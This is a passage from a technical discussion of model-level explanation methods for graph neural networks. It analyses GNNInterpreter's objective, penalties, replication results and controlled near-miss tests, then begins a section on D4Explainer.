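GNNInterpreter fixes the number of nodes, gives every possible edge a probability and every node a probability for each type, and adjusts all these probabilities together by gradient ascent. It has no generator to train and doesn't build its graph in steps. With 20 nodes and MUTAG's seven atom types, there are 190 edge probabilities and 140 type probabilities. Wang and Shen return to the input optimisation that works for images, but avoid fractional bonds by treating each fraction as a probability, so a bond with a value of 0.4 appears in 40% of the graphs sampled.

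### The objective

The method looks for the graph that maximises

$$L(G)=\phi_c(A,Z,X)+\mu\,\mathrm{sim}_{\cos}\left(\psi(A,Z,X),\bar{\psi}_c\right)$$

Alongside the adjacency matrix $A$ and the node features $X$, $Z$ holds the edge features, such as the colours in Cyclicity.

The first term, $\phi_c$, is the classifier's score for the target class before softmax. Softmax flattens large differences between scores. With two classes, a lead of 5 points gives a probability of 0.9933 and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995, so a search that maximised the probability would have almost no gradient to follow between them. The raw score doesn't level off in this way, but it ignores the other classes. In the two-class case, raising both scores equally increases $\phi_c$ but not the target class's probability.

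The second term is the cosine similarity between the graph's embedding, $\psi$, and $\bar{\psi}_c$, the average embedding of the training graphs in the target class. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. If the class average were (3, 4), an embedding of (6, 8) would score 1 because it points in the same direction, and (4, 3) would score 0.96.

The weight $\mu$ sets how much the similarity term counts. Wang and Shen set it to 10 for MUTAG, because molecules must obey chemical rules, and to 1 for every other dataset. At $\mu=10$, raising the similarity from 0.96 to 1 adds as much to the objective as 0.4 points of class score. Because the similarity term contributes at most $\mu$ and the class score has no upper limit, a strange graph can still get the highest total if its class score is high enough to offset its lower similarity.

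Wang and Shen use the similarity term in place of XGNN's hand-written rules. They argue that the classifier has already learned an abstract picture of each class, so a graph whose embedding is close to the class average should resemble real members of the class. This is a reasonable hope, but the embedding keeps only what the classifier needed to separate the classes. The classifier was not trained to count bonds, so a carbon atom with five bonds may barely change the embedding.

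### Drawing graphs that have gradients

Each pair of nodes $i$ and $j$ has its own probability $\theta_{ij}$ of being joined, regardless of the other edges. Wang and Shen call this a Gilbert random graph, after a 1959 model by Edgar Gilbert, although Gilbert's version uses one probability for all pairs. They preferred it to the Erdős–Rényi model, which fixes the number of edges in advance, because they wanted the search to find out how many edges the explanation needs. Node and edge features are independent too, so the probability of a whole graph is a product:

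$$P(G)=\prod_{i}P(x_i)\prod_{(i,j)}P(z_{ij})P(a_{ij})$$

An ordinary draw from this distribution is useless for gradient ascent. If $\theta$ rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the draw still returns 0 or 1, and there is no slope that links the result to the change. GNNInterpreter replaces the draw with one from the Concrete distribution, a continuous approximation whose values usually fall close to 0 or 1. It also uses the reparameterisation trick, which moves the randomness into a separate number. The method draws $\varepsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then computes the edge's value with a smooth formula:

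$$\tilde{a}_{ij}=\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\omega_{ij}+\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)}{\tau}\right),\qquad \omega_{ij}=\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}}$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts $\omega$, the log-odds of the edge, which is 0 when the edge's probability $\theta$ is 0.5 and 3 when $\theta$ is about 0.95. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the values come to 0 or 1, and Wang and Shen set it to 0.2 throughout.

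An undecided edge has $\omega=0$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.7, then $\log 0.7-\log 0.3$ is 0.847, dividing by 0.2 gives 4.24, and the sigmoid of that is 0.986, so the edge is almost fully present. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the value is 0.014. The value exceeds 0.5 exactly when $\varepsilon$ is above $1-\theta$, which happens with probability $\theta$, so rounding it would recover the ordinary draw.

With $\varepsilon$ held at 0.7, the edge's value rises by about 0.07 for each unit of $\omega$. Suppose that, according to the classifier's gradient, $L$ would rise by 2 (an invented figure) for each unit of the edge's value. $L$ then rises by about 0.14 for each unit of $\omega$. At Wang and Shen's learning rate of 1, one step moves $\omega$ from 0 to 0.14 and the edge's probability from 0.5 to 0.535.

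A higher temperature would give steeper slopes, but edge values would be further from 0 or 1. At $\tau=1$, the same draw gives 0.70, with a slope of 0.21. Even at $\tau=0.2$, about 22% of draws for an edge with probability 0.5 fall between 0.1 and 0.9. This share drops to about 4% when the edge's probability reaches 0.95, so the classifier receives fewer intermediate values as the edge probabilities approach 0 or 1.

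For node types and edge colours, the method uses the same trick with a softmax in place of the sigmoid. Continuous features, such as the temperature readings that XGNN can't handle, don't need it because they already have gradients.

Wang and Shen also adapt the classifier's message passing to these graphs, without changing its trained weights. Every pair of nodes exchanges messages, and each message is scaled by the degree to which the edge between them is present. GNNInterpreter therefore needs access to the classifier's gradients and embeddings, whereas XGNN needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

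### The search and its penalties

The search first computes the average embedding of the target class. In each iteration it draws ten relaxed graphs, averages $L$ over them, applies the penalties, and updates all the parameters by gradient ascent. Once the search converges, it converts the log-odds to probabilities and draws ordinary graphs from them, with every edge either present or absent.

GNNInterpreter uses four penalties. Two of them, L1 and L2 regularisation, penalise large values of $\omega$ to keep the sigmoid from saturating. At $\omega=5$ an edge's probability is 0.993 and barely changes as $\omega$ changes, so an early mistake would be hard to reverse. Wang and Shen add that these penalties are widely used to encourage sparsity, but here they can't make the graph sparse by themselves, because they pull $\omega$ towards 0, which means a probability of 0.5. With 190 possible edges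 at that probability, the graph would have 95 edges on average.

The edge budget keeps the graph from growing by repeating a pattern:

$$R_b=\mathrm{softplus}\left(\sum\theta_{ij}-B\right)^2,\qquad \mathrm{softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^{x})$$

The sum is the expected number of edges, and $B$ is the intended maximum. The penalty is close to zero when the expected number is well below $B$, 0.48 when it equals $B$, and about 100 when it exceeds $B$ by ten. The penalty's weight rises gradually from zero over the first 500 iterations, so the search can explore larger graphs before it has to shrink them.

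The connectivity incentive uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise differences in probability between edges that share a node. Two edges at 0.9 incur no penalty, while one at 0.9 and one at 0.1 incur a penalty of 1.76. The name is a little misleading, since two edges at 0.1 also incur no penalty. The term favours nodes that are joined either to everything or to nothing, which suits a tight cluster but works against a chain. Wang and Shen set its weight to zero for six of their 17 classes, including wheels, grids and stars. Unlike XGNN, GNNInterpreter does not guarantee that its graphs are connected.

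### The independence assumption

Bonds in a molecule are not independent, because each one uses up valency that another could have used. Wang and Shen concede that the independence assumption may not always hold, but they call it a standard simplification and argue that it applies only when the method draws a graph. During the search, the gradient for each edge passes through the classifier's message passing, which mixes information from across the graph, so the search takes the other edges into account when it adjusts each edge's probability.

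The defence works when a class has one pattern. If a nitro group raises the score, the search can push the probabilities of all its bonds towards 1, and independent draws will then reproduce the group nearly every time. The defence fails when a class has alternative patterns. Suppose an atom has one free bond, which either a chlorine or a bromine could take. If each bond has an independent probability of 0.5, half of the graphs will contain exactly one of the two, a quarter will contain both, and a quarter neither. The only way to get exactly one every time is to set one probability to 1 and the other to 0, which always produces the same choice.

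A further consequence, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that before the penalties there is always a best solution in which every edge has a probability of 0 or 1. This is because, when edges are independent and all the other probabilities are fixed, the expected value of $L$ is a linear function of any one $\theta$, so it reaches its maximum at one end of that $\theta$'s range. Although the method is set up to learn a distribution over graphs, it is therefore essentially searching for a single graph.

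### The published scores

Wang and Shen generated 1,000 explanation graphs per class and averaged the target-class probability. On MUTAG, GNNInterpreter averaged 1.000 for both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.000. XGNN, run on the same classifier with its original settings, averaged 0.986 for "mutagenic" and 0.991 for "non-mutagenic".

This gap is weak evidence that GNNInterpreter's explanations are better, especially for "non-mutagenic", where random graphs already reach 0.932. The zero deviation is also less impressive than it looks, because the 1,000 graphs came from one trained distribution and would be nearly identical if its probabilities had settled near 0 and 1.

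The two methods' graphs differ more than their scores. GNNInterpreter's mutagenic example contains five nitro groups and XGNN's contains one. Wang and Shen count this in GNNInterpreter's favour because mutagens in MUTAG tend to have more nitro groups. But five nitro groups take up 15 atoms, and the average molecule in the dataset has only 18. The graph makes the classifier's preference obvious but looks little like the molecules the classifier will receive.

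On the synthetic datasets, most averages were above 0.98. The explanations for the house and for five fully connected nodes matched the motifs exactly. Those for the house with diagonals and for four fully connected nodes did not, yet the classifier gave them a probability of 1, so Wang and Shen ran follow-up tests to find out why. They also tested GNNInterpreter on ColorConsistency, a dataset in which every edge should have the colour made by mixing the colours of its two nodes. XGNN can't be used on this dataset because the edges are coloured. GNNInterpreter averaged 0.968 for the "consistent" class, but the graph shown breaks the colour rule, so the classifier can apparently label a graph "consistent" even when some edges are wrong.

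The weakest result was 0.742 for Lollipop, the class of graphs with a fully connected head and a long tail. Wang and Shen call this reasonably high next to the 0.2 expected from guessing among five classes. But the standard deviation was 0.360, so the same trained distribution produced some graphs that the classifier accepted as lollipops and others that it rejected. Lollipops may be hard to separate from the Shape dataset's "everything else" class, which includes random graphs dense enough to resemble a lollipop's head.

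### What happens with other random seeds

A single trained distribution can't show how often the search succeeds. Vasilcoiu, Stessen and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] GNNInterpreter*, repeated the experiments with 100 random seeds per class. They used the published code and tuned the weights where necessary. They counted a run as good if its graphs averaged at least 0.9.

| Dataset | Class | Wang and Shen | Random graphs | Rerun, mean of 100 seeds | Good runs |
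|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.068 | 0.999 | 100% |
| MUTAG | Non-mutagenic | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.943 | 87% |
| Cyclicity | Red cyclic | 1.000 | 0.023 | 0.926 | 84% |
| Cyclicity | Green cyclic | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.665 | 22% |
| Cyclicity | Acyclic | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.525 | 37% |
| Motif | House | 0.918 | 0.000 | 0.787 | 41% |
| Motif | House with diagonals | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 11% |
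| Motif | Four connected nodes | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.077 | 6% |
| Motif | Five connected nodes | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.131 | 7% |
| Shape | Lollipop | 0.742 | 0.214 | 0.222 | 0% |
| Shape | Wheel | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.840 | 45% |
| Shape | Grid | 0.996 | 0.151 | 0.782 | 2% |
| Shape | Star | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

For most classes, the best of the 100 seeds came close to the published figure, so that figure reflects what GNNInterpreter can reach from a good starting point. A single run on a class like the four connected nodes will probably produce nothing useful. For "acyclic" in Cyclicity, the average run did much worse than random graphs. The comparison with XGNN on MUTAG also differed from the published one. XGNN averaged 0.987 for "mutagenic" and 0.999 for "non-mutagenic", which put it ahead of GNNInterpreter on the second class.

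Vasilcoiu and colleagues trace the instability mainly to small graphs. Where one edge can complete or break a cycle, the class probability jumps between 0 and 1, so the relaxed objective lacks a smooth gradient. To test this, they added Reddit-Binary, a set of 2,000 discussion threads with hundreds of users each. Over ten seeds, GNNInterpreter averaged 0.845 for question-and-answer threads, and its graphs showed the expected pattern of a few users answering many others.

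Size can't be the whole explanation, because MUTAG has the smallest graphs and GNNInterpreter still succeeded on every seed for its "mutagenic" class, as it did for Star. Partial evidence may count towards both of these classes, since each additional nitro group or spoke could raise the score a little. By contrast, three-quarters of a fully connected motif may not raise the score at all.

The replication's own results for Lollipop are inconsistent. The best of 100 seeds reached 0.43, but an earlier trial with the same penalty weights averaged 0.79 over five seeds. The team used two versions of the code, which may explain the difference.

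### Choosing the weights

The settings used to produce the published scores varied widely. Wang and Shen chose the four penalty weights separately for each class by grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. The last column gives the budget weights that Vasilcoiu and colleagues found in Wang and Shen's notebooks.

| Class | L1 | L2 | Budget | Connectivity | Budget in the notebooks |
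|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 10 | 5 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-mutagenic | 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cyclic | 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Green cyclic | 10 | 5 | 2,000 | 50 | 1 |
| House | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Five connected nodes | 10 | 5 | 10,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Lollipop | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Star | 10 | 2 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The budget weights range from 1 to 10,000. At 10,000, a graph that exactly meets its budget incurs a penalty of about 4,800, far larger than any plausible class score. The penalty falls below 1 only when the expected number of edges is nearly five under the stated maximum. Red and green cycles follow the same rule with the colours swapped, yet their budget weights differ by a factor of five, so the best value seems to depend as much on quirks of the classifier as on the pattern.

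With the paper's weights, Vasilcoiu's team got empty graphs for all four Motif classes and scores of zero for all four Shape classes in their replication. The code also adjusts the budget weight during the search, which the paper doesn't mention. It lowers the weight until the target-class probability reaches 0.9, then raises it to shrink the graph, and stops once the graph is small enough and still scores 0.9. Two versions of this mechanism gave very different results on Motif, with explanation graphs of around 20 nodes in one and 80 to 100 in the other. The team wrote to the paper's authors about the discrepancies and received no reply.

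A grid search also needs a way to choose the best result, and Yue and colleagues argue that GNNInterpreter has none, so its users have to tune it by hand. Choosing the settings with the highest target-class probability would favour the nonsense graphs that the similarity term is meant to prevent. If users choose by eye, their idea of what a house or a mutagen should look like influences which explanation they keep. On a synthetic dataset with a known motif, the classifier could then appear to have learned the motif when the tuning had supplied part of it.

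This weakens the claim that GNNInterpreter needs no domain knowledge. Its users make judgements similar to those behind XGNN's valency rule when they choose a budget weight of 2,000 over 10,000. XGNN's rule is written down, so anyone can read and dispute it, but a reader of GNNInterpreter's finished explanation can't see the judgements behind it.

### Does the similarity term work?

The main evidence for the similarity term is the earlier mutagenic example, which lost its nitro groups when Wang and Shen removed the term. They show two graphs with the term and two without it.

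Vasilcoiu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 seeds, setting $\mu$ to 10 and then to 0. For 19 seeds, both settings produced the same explanation graph with the same class score. For the remaining seed, the search reached the target class only with the term included.

Identical results are surprising because the term should change the gradient at every step. Early stopping is one possible cause. The replication's MUTAG runs lasted less than a second on average, and if a search ends after a few steps, its graph depends mostly on the random start, which was the same in both conditions. The results would also be identical if a fault kept the term from affecting the search. Nobody has reported testing either explanation, but logging the similarity during a run would probably show which is correct.

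The reasoning behind the embedding term is still sound, but the evidence that this particular term solves the problem is weak. It consists of two graphs per condition, and the only published attempt to repeat the result failed. Even with the term switched on, the replication's MUTAG graphs scored highly but didn't look like the dataset's molecules.

### What an average hides

An average embedding represents a class well only if the members are alike. If half the graphs in a class contain one pattern, with embedding (1, 0), and half contain another, with embedding (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5). Graphs of either kind have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to this average. A hybrid containing both patterns, with embedding (0.7, 0.7), has a similarity of 1, though no graph in the class looks like it. At $\mu=10$, the hybrid's weighted similarity is 2.9 higher than that of the real members.

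Uneven groups cause a different distortion. If 90% of the graphs contain the first pattern, the average is (0.9, 0.1), and its similarity is 0.99 to the common pattern and 0.11 to the rare one. The rare pattern's class score would have to be almost nine points higher than the common pattern's for the search to return it.

In the Cyclicity dataset, the "acyclic" class includes both trees and graphs with a mixed-colour cycle. Wang and Shen's explanation graph correctly shows mixed-colour cycles, but a reader couldn't tell from this graph alone that the class also includes trees.

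*MAGE* also argues that the average embedding misses structures essential to molecules, such as rings. On MUTAG, however, rings are common in both classes, so a classifier could ignore them, and an explanation without rings would then be faithful to it. Their absence is a failure only if the classifier uses them.

Wang and Shen acknowledge that a class may have several patterns and suggest running the method again from different random starts, which is feasible because each run takes less than a minute. They show several explanations per class found this way. But every run uses the same average as its target, so runs still tend towards the common pattern or the hybrid, and there is no way to know whether all the patterns have been found. A more direct remedy would be to group the training graphs by their embeddings and run the search once for each group's average.

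*On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) objects to XGNN's assumption that one graph can represent a class, and argues for a set of patterns that together cover all of the classifier's decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GNNAnatomy*, add that maximising the class score favours graphs the classifier has learned thoroughly. The search may therefore miss other structures that the classifier relies on for graphs it has only partly learned and classifies with less confidence.

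Lu's team therefore count how often each of 29 small connected shapes, with three to five nodes, occurs in every real graph, rather than generating new graphs. They then train a single-layer model to predict the classifier's output from these counts. The explanation for a class is the shape that contributes most to it, and users can select part of a class to see whether a different shape matters there. The method includes the less confident predictions, but it covers only small shapes and ignores node features, so it couldn't tell a nitro group from any other atom with two neighbours attached.

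The target-class probability doesn't reveal these omissions, since a graph showing one pattern out of four can score 1.000. *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* proposes measuring them directly. It defines "sufficiency risk", a criterion for whether a set of explanations adequately represents how the classifier recognises a class, and derives upper bounds on it that hold however the data are distributed. Three metrics based on these bounds measure how sufficient the explanations are, how efficiently they achieve this, and how much they repeat each other. In tests of three explanation methods on four real datasets, the metrics showed differences in quality that the class scores did not.

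## Controlled tests of GNNInterpreter's explanations

For two classes of the Motif dataset, House-X (the house with both diagonals) and Complete-4 (four fully connected nodes), the classifier gave GNNInterpreter's explanation graphs a target-class probability of 1, although the graphs didn't match the motifs. Either the search had found a meaningless high-scoring graph, or the classifier had learned something other than the motif. Inspecting the explanation graphs can't show which is true, so Wang and Shen built new graphs that the classifier should label differently in each case.

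### Turning an explanation into a prediction

Wang and Shen compared each explanation graph with the true motif and wrote a rule describing what the two had in common. They then looked for other motifs that satisfy the rule, attached them to ordinary graphs, and ran the classifier on the resulting graphs. These graphs belong to "Others", the class without a special motif, because they don't contain the true motif. A classifier that recognises the exact motif will label them "Others", while one that follows the rule will assign them to the target class.

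Test accuracy can't distinguish these classifiers if both rules fit the data. In a small example from *Graph Classification with GNNs* (2024), graphs in one class contain an orange, a blue and a green node joined in a fixed pattern, and graphs in the other contain only pieces of that pattern. The training data include no graph that has all three colours without the connections. A trained network responds to the colours if it puts such a graph in the first class, and to the connections if it puts it in the second.

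Even GNNs designed to output an explanation along with each label need checks of this kind. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that the explanation can be "unambiguously unrelated" to how the network infers the label.

### Near-misses for House-X and Complete-4

In the true House-X motif, the purple node is the tip of the roof, the green and blue nodes are the upper corners of the square, and the orange and red nodes are the lower corners. Wang and Shen's rule for this class was that the orange and red nodes each have three neighbours, none of them purple, and that the green and blue nodes each have four neighbours in different colours. Their rule for Complete-4 was that every node has three neighbours in different colours.

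They found eight near-misses for House-X and seven for Complete-4. They attached each near-miss to the same node of each of 5,000 base graphs, so the sets of graphs for one class differ only in the motif. The base graphs came from the Rome collection, which has 11,534 graphs of 10 to 100 nodes and also supplied the base graphs for the Motif dataset. The table gives the number of graphs, out of 5,000, that the classifier assigned to the target class. The two columns use different near-misses.

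| Attached motif | Labelled House-X | Labelled Complete-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss 1 | 3,566 | 2,969 |
| Near-miss 2 | 2,749 | 3,014 |
| Near-miss 3 | 3,192 | 2,983 |
| Near-miss 4 | 3,030 | 3,011 |
| Near-miss 5 | 2,817 | 2,986 |
| Near-miss 6 | 4,403 | 3,033 |
| Near-miss 7 | 3,318 | 2 |
| Near-miss 8 | 3,304 | – |
| True motif | 4,990 | 5,000 |

The classifier had 99.64% test accuracy but mislabeled 55% to 88% of the House-X near-misses. The explanation had pointed to a real weakness that did not show up on the test set.

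The way Wang and Shen made the dataset probably explains the gap. For each "Others" graph, they took one of the four motifs, removed a random edge, and attached the damaged motif to a base graph. Removing an edge takes a neighbour away from two nodes, so every near-miss in the training data had the wrong neighbour counts. The classifier could learn to reject them by checking counts and colours, without learning how the whole motif fits together. The new near-misses revealed this shortcut because they satisfy the rule about neighbours without being the motif, which would not be true of a test set made in the same way as the training data.

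The experiment has no control for the base graphs, but the damaged motifs can serve as one. They break the rule, sit on the same kind of base graph, and nearly always get the correct label, so the base graphs alone are unlikely to explain the wrong House-X labels.

The House-X rule is still only part of what the classifier uses. If the classifier used only this rule, it would have given the House-X label to the near-misses as often as to the true motif. It gave that label to 99.8% of graphs with the true motif, but to an average of 66% of graphs with a near-miss. The rate also varied among the near-misses, possibly because the rule does not specify how many neighbours the purple node has.

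### The exception

Near-miss 7 for Complete-4 satisfies the rule as fully as the other six, yet the classifier assigned it to the target class in only two of 5,000 graphs. Its average Complete-4 probability was 0.0004, against about 0.59 for the others. Wang and Shen conclude that the results confirm their analysis of this class, but they don't discuss this exception, which shows that satisfying the rule is not sufficient for the Complete-4 label. The classifier must also respond to something that the true motif and the other six near-misses share and near-miss 7 lacks. Comparing the motifs might reveal what it is, and new near-misses could then test a revised rule in the same way.

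The other six results all fall between 59.4% and 60.7%. The classifier seems to respond almost identically to these motifs, so the six results are closer to one repeated finding than to independent confirmations. Because all six used the same base graphs, the base graph may largely determine whether the classifier accepts the near-miss.

Training cannot prevent every mistake of this kind in this type of classifier. The rule implies that the four nodes of Complete-4 have four different colours. One can colour the eight corners of a cube with the same four colours so that opposite corners match. Each corner then has three neighbours, one in each of the other colours, just like the nodes of Complete-4, so every GCN layer gives it the same vector as the Complete-4 node of its colour. The classifier for Motif averages the node vectors, and the average over the cube's eight corners equals the average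 over the motif's four nodes, so the classifier must give the cube and the motif identical scores when neither has a base graph attached. Adding the vectors instead of averaging them would separate the two, because the cube's total is twice as large.

A near-miss test can thus expose a limit of the architecture as well as a shortcut learned in training. The distinction matters to someone who wants to repair the classifier, because extra training examples would fix only the shortcut, though it may not matter to someone who just wants to know which graphs the classifier will get wrong.

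### Counting nitro groups

The explanation graph for MUTAG's "mutagenic" class contained five nitro groups, which suggested that the classifier responds to the number of nitro groups in a molecule. To test this, Wang and Shen generated 1,000 random graphs with five to ten nodes and attached five groups of three nodes to each. Zero to five of these groups were nitro groups, and the rest were random.

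| Nitro groups | Average mutagen probability | Graphs labelled mutagenic, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 35 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 242 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 604 |
| 5 | 0.929 | 929 |

The steady rise supports the explanation, and keeping the number of nodes fixed rules out size as the cause. But each added nitro group also replaced a random group. The number of random nodes fell from 15 in the graphs with no nitro groups to zero in those with five, so part of the rise could come from removing atoms that count against mutagenicity. Using a group common in both classes instead of random groups would have isolated the effect of the nitro groups.

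Most graphs needed four nitro groups before the classifier labelled them mutagenic. Four groups would make up two-thirds of an average MUTAG molecule, so nitro groups alone are unlikely to explain the classifier's high accuracy on real molecules. The classifier may also rely on carbon rings, which the nitro test did not vary. Vasilcoiu and colleagues note that the 1991 study behind the dataset lists three or more fused rings among the main factors in mutagenicity.

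A different classifier predicts mutagenicity with 89% accuracy without counting nitro groups. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) builds a GNN out of decision trees, so that people can read its rules directly. The network counts atoms with three neighbours that each have at least two neighbours of their own, and it labels a molecule mutagenic if it has four or more such atoms.

The atoms counted in Müller's rule are mostly those where rings fuse or where a group joins a ring. Nitrobenzene, a single ring with one nitro group, has one such atom. 1-Nitropyrene, a well-known mutagen with four fused rings, also has only one nitro group but has seven such atoms. Wang and Shen's artificial graphs with one nitro group had an average mutagen probability of 0.035. Their classifier may not use Müller's rule, but testing few and many rings with few and many nitro groups, in all four combinations,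 would show how much each factor contributes.

### Mean pooling and the base graphs

The classifiers for MUTAG and Motif both use mean pooling. Longa and colleagues chose sum pooling for some of their experiments because averaging prevents a network from counting how often a motif occurs. After averaging, the MUTAG classifier has information about the share of the molecule that nitro groups make up, but not directly about their number, so Wang and Shen's conclusion that the number of nitro groups is the discriminative feature needs rewording.

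The test can't separate the effect of the number of nitro groups from that of their share of the nodes, because the graphs all had 20 to 25 nodes and the two rose together. If the share matters rather than the number, five nitro groups in a 40-node graph should give roughly the same mutagen probability as three groups in the test graphs, since both make up about 40% of the nodes. That probability would be nearer 0.24 than 0.93.

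Averaging may also explain why one explanation graph in Vasilcoiu's replication had a target-class probability of only 0.62, even though it matched the House-X motif exactly. In Wang and Shen's test, the true motif attached to base graphs averaged 0.998. Motif graphs have about 57 nodes on average, so the motif usually contributes less than a tenth of the embedding. When the motif stands alone, it determines the whole embedding, which may be unlike any produced in training. Even a classifier that recognizes House-X well within larger graphs may therefore give a different small graph a higher score. Some of the mismatch that started this investigation could come from the size of the explanation graph rather than from what the classifier learned.

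The base graphs are a bigger problem for the nitro test than for the motif tests, because random graphs with nitro groups attached don't resemble molecules, whereas Rome graphs with a motif attached closely resemble the Motif training data. *GInX-Eval* raises the same concern about explanations of single predictions, where graphs unlike the training data distort the usual faithfulness scores. It instead removes edges and retrains the model to measure how informative those edges were. For MUTAG, a simpler improvement would be to start from real molecules and replace their nitro groups with other groups.

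### Classes assigned by default

The explanation graph for "non-mutagenic" had a probability of 1 but no recognisable pattern, and it contained no oxygen. Wang and Shen took this as a sign that the classifier assigns "non-mutagenic" by default unless it finds enough evidence for the other class. They call this problem bias attribution and credit Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) with describing it in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*.

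The name comes from the bias terms in a neural network, learned constants that the network adds whatever the input. Suppose the score for "non-mutagenic" is always 3, and the score for "mutagenic" is 0.8 for each nitro group. A graph with no nitro groups scores 3 against 0, which softmax turns into a 95% probability of "non-mutagenic". The label changes at the fourth nitro group, when the mutagenic score reaches 3.2. The 3 doesn't depend on the graph, so no part of the graph can explain the default label.

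Müller's group found a clear case in BA-2Motifs, a dataset of 1,000 graphs that each contain either a house or a five-node cycle. Their network classified the test graphs perfectly, but its final decision tree checks only whether at least five nodes belong to a house. It labels every other graph "cycle", so the network never learned to detect cycles. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) makes the general point that an explainer can't recover a motif the network does not use.

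An instance-level method could correctly mark nothing as important on such a classifier, so Wang and Shen's further claim that any such method must fail is too strong. In *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark that tests explanation methods on molecular classifiers with known rules, all but one method performed ideally on molecules without the motif that the classifier responds to. A model-level method cannot show as easily that nothing is important, since it must return some graph, and readers may look for meaning in it.

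A baseline of random graphs helps identify such cases. Wang and Shen gave each classifier 1,000 random graphs with the dataset's average number of nodes. Vasilcoiu's team did a similar check on Reddit-Binary with graphs of up to 50 nodes. The table shows the class that each two-class or three-class classifier favoured.

| Dataset | Favoured class | Random graphs | GNNInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
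| MUTAG | Non-mutagenic | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Is_Acyclic | Acyclic | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Cyclicity | Acyclic | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| ColorConsistency | Inconsistent | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Reddit-Binary | Discussion | 0.989 | 0.989 |

On Reddit-Binary, GNNInterpreter's graphs for "discussion" did no better than random ones, and Vasilcoiu and colleagues describe them as nearly random in appearance.

The MUTAG result counts against the target-class probability even more than the average score suggests. The random graphs' scores had a standard deviation of 0.251, which is about the largest possible for values between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.932. Nearly all of the scores must therefore have been close to 0 or 1. About 93 in 100 random graphs score close to 1 for "non-mutagenic", so one or two draws would usually be enough to match GNNInterpreter. For "mutagenic", about 7 in 100 score close to 1, so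 50 draws would have a 97% chance of including at least one. Wang and Shen argue that a score close to 1 indicates that a graph contains the features the classifier tries to detect, but on this classifier a random graph can get such a score by chance.

A classifier can give random graphs a high score for a class because that class is correct, not because it is the default. A graph with random colours almost certainly breaks ColorConsistency's colour rule, so "inconsistent" is the right answer. But on Is_Acyclic, "acyclic" is wrong for nearly all the random graphs.

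For MUTAG, the nitro test strengthens the case for a default class, because the classifier labeled 984 of the 1,000 graphs without nitro groups "non-mutagenic". However, the classifier could instead be treating halogens as evidence for that label. Four of the dataset's seven atom types are halogens (fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine), so more than half of the atoms in the random graphs would be halogens if all seven types were used equally often. XGNN's experiments on another MUTAG classifier linked halogens to the non-mutagenic class. Running the classifier on graphs made only of carbon would help distinguish between the two explanations.

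### How much came from the explanation?

Wang and Shen derived the House-X and Complete-4 rules from what the explanation graph and the true motif had in common. Someone who knew only the true motif could have rewired it, kept the neighbour counts, and perhaps misled the classifier just as often. The tests show that the rules describe real weaknesses, but they don't measure how much GNNInterpreter helped to find them. A fair comparison would give one group the motif alone and another the motif and the explanation, then count how often the classifier mislabels each group's near-misses. Most real datasets have no known motif to compare with, so reading a rule off the explanation graph would be harder.

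Vasilcoiu's team found it impractical to extract a rule from their explanation graphs for Motif. These graphs also reached a probability of 1, but they were much larger than the published ones. The procedure works only when the explanation is small enough for a person to summarise.

Other predictions from the same explanations have not been tested. Wang and Shen inferred that the Shape classifier recognises a wheel by several triangles sharing one node, and warned that it would misclassify other graphs with this feature. A windmill graph, whose triangles meet at the centre but have no rim connecting them, would test this directly. They also did not run the reverse of the near-miss test, in which a motif is removed from graphs that contain it. The evaluation of GIN-Graph includes this reverse test.

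Testing on a classifier with a known rule would avoid much of this guesswork. *WOMBAT*'s classifiers follow their rules exactly, so any mismatch between the rule and an explanation comes from the explanation method. *WOMBAT* tested methods that explain single predictions and found that GNNExplainer mostly failed to beat a random baseline. Yet Vasilcoiu and colleagues had judged GNNExplainer's MUTAG explanations more faithful than GNNInterpreter's because they showed carbon rings and a nitro group. GNNExplainer marks parts of real molecules, so its output can contain realistic rings whether or not the classifier uses them. Running GNNInterpreter on classifiers like *WOMBAT*'s would show whether its graphs recover a known rule.

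## D4Explainer: denoising random graphs under the classifier's guidance

GNNInterpreter uses only an average embedding from the classifier to steer its explanations towards real graphs. D4Explainer instead trains a second network on the dataset to repair damaged graphs. To explain a class, it starts from a random graph and repairs it over many rounds. In each round, it keeps the repair that the classifier scores highest. Chen and colleagues designed it to produce graphs that score well and stay in-distribution.

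### Noise that flips edges

A diffusion model learns to undo gradual damage to its training data, and can then turn pure noise into new data. Image models damage the data by adding small random numbers to the pixels. According to *DeFoG* (2024), which presents a later graph generator, the first graph versions did the same to the adjacency matrix, and discrete versions followed because they fit graphs more naturally. D4Explainer builds on a discrete model from *Diffusion Models for Graphs Benefit From Discrete State Spaces* (2022), which found that discrete noise can improve the generated graphs and makes generation much more efficient.

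At step $t$, every pair of nodes changes its state with probability $\beta_t$. An existing edge disappears, or a missing one appears:

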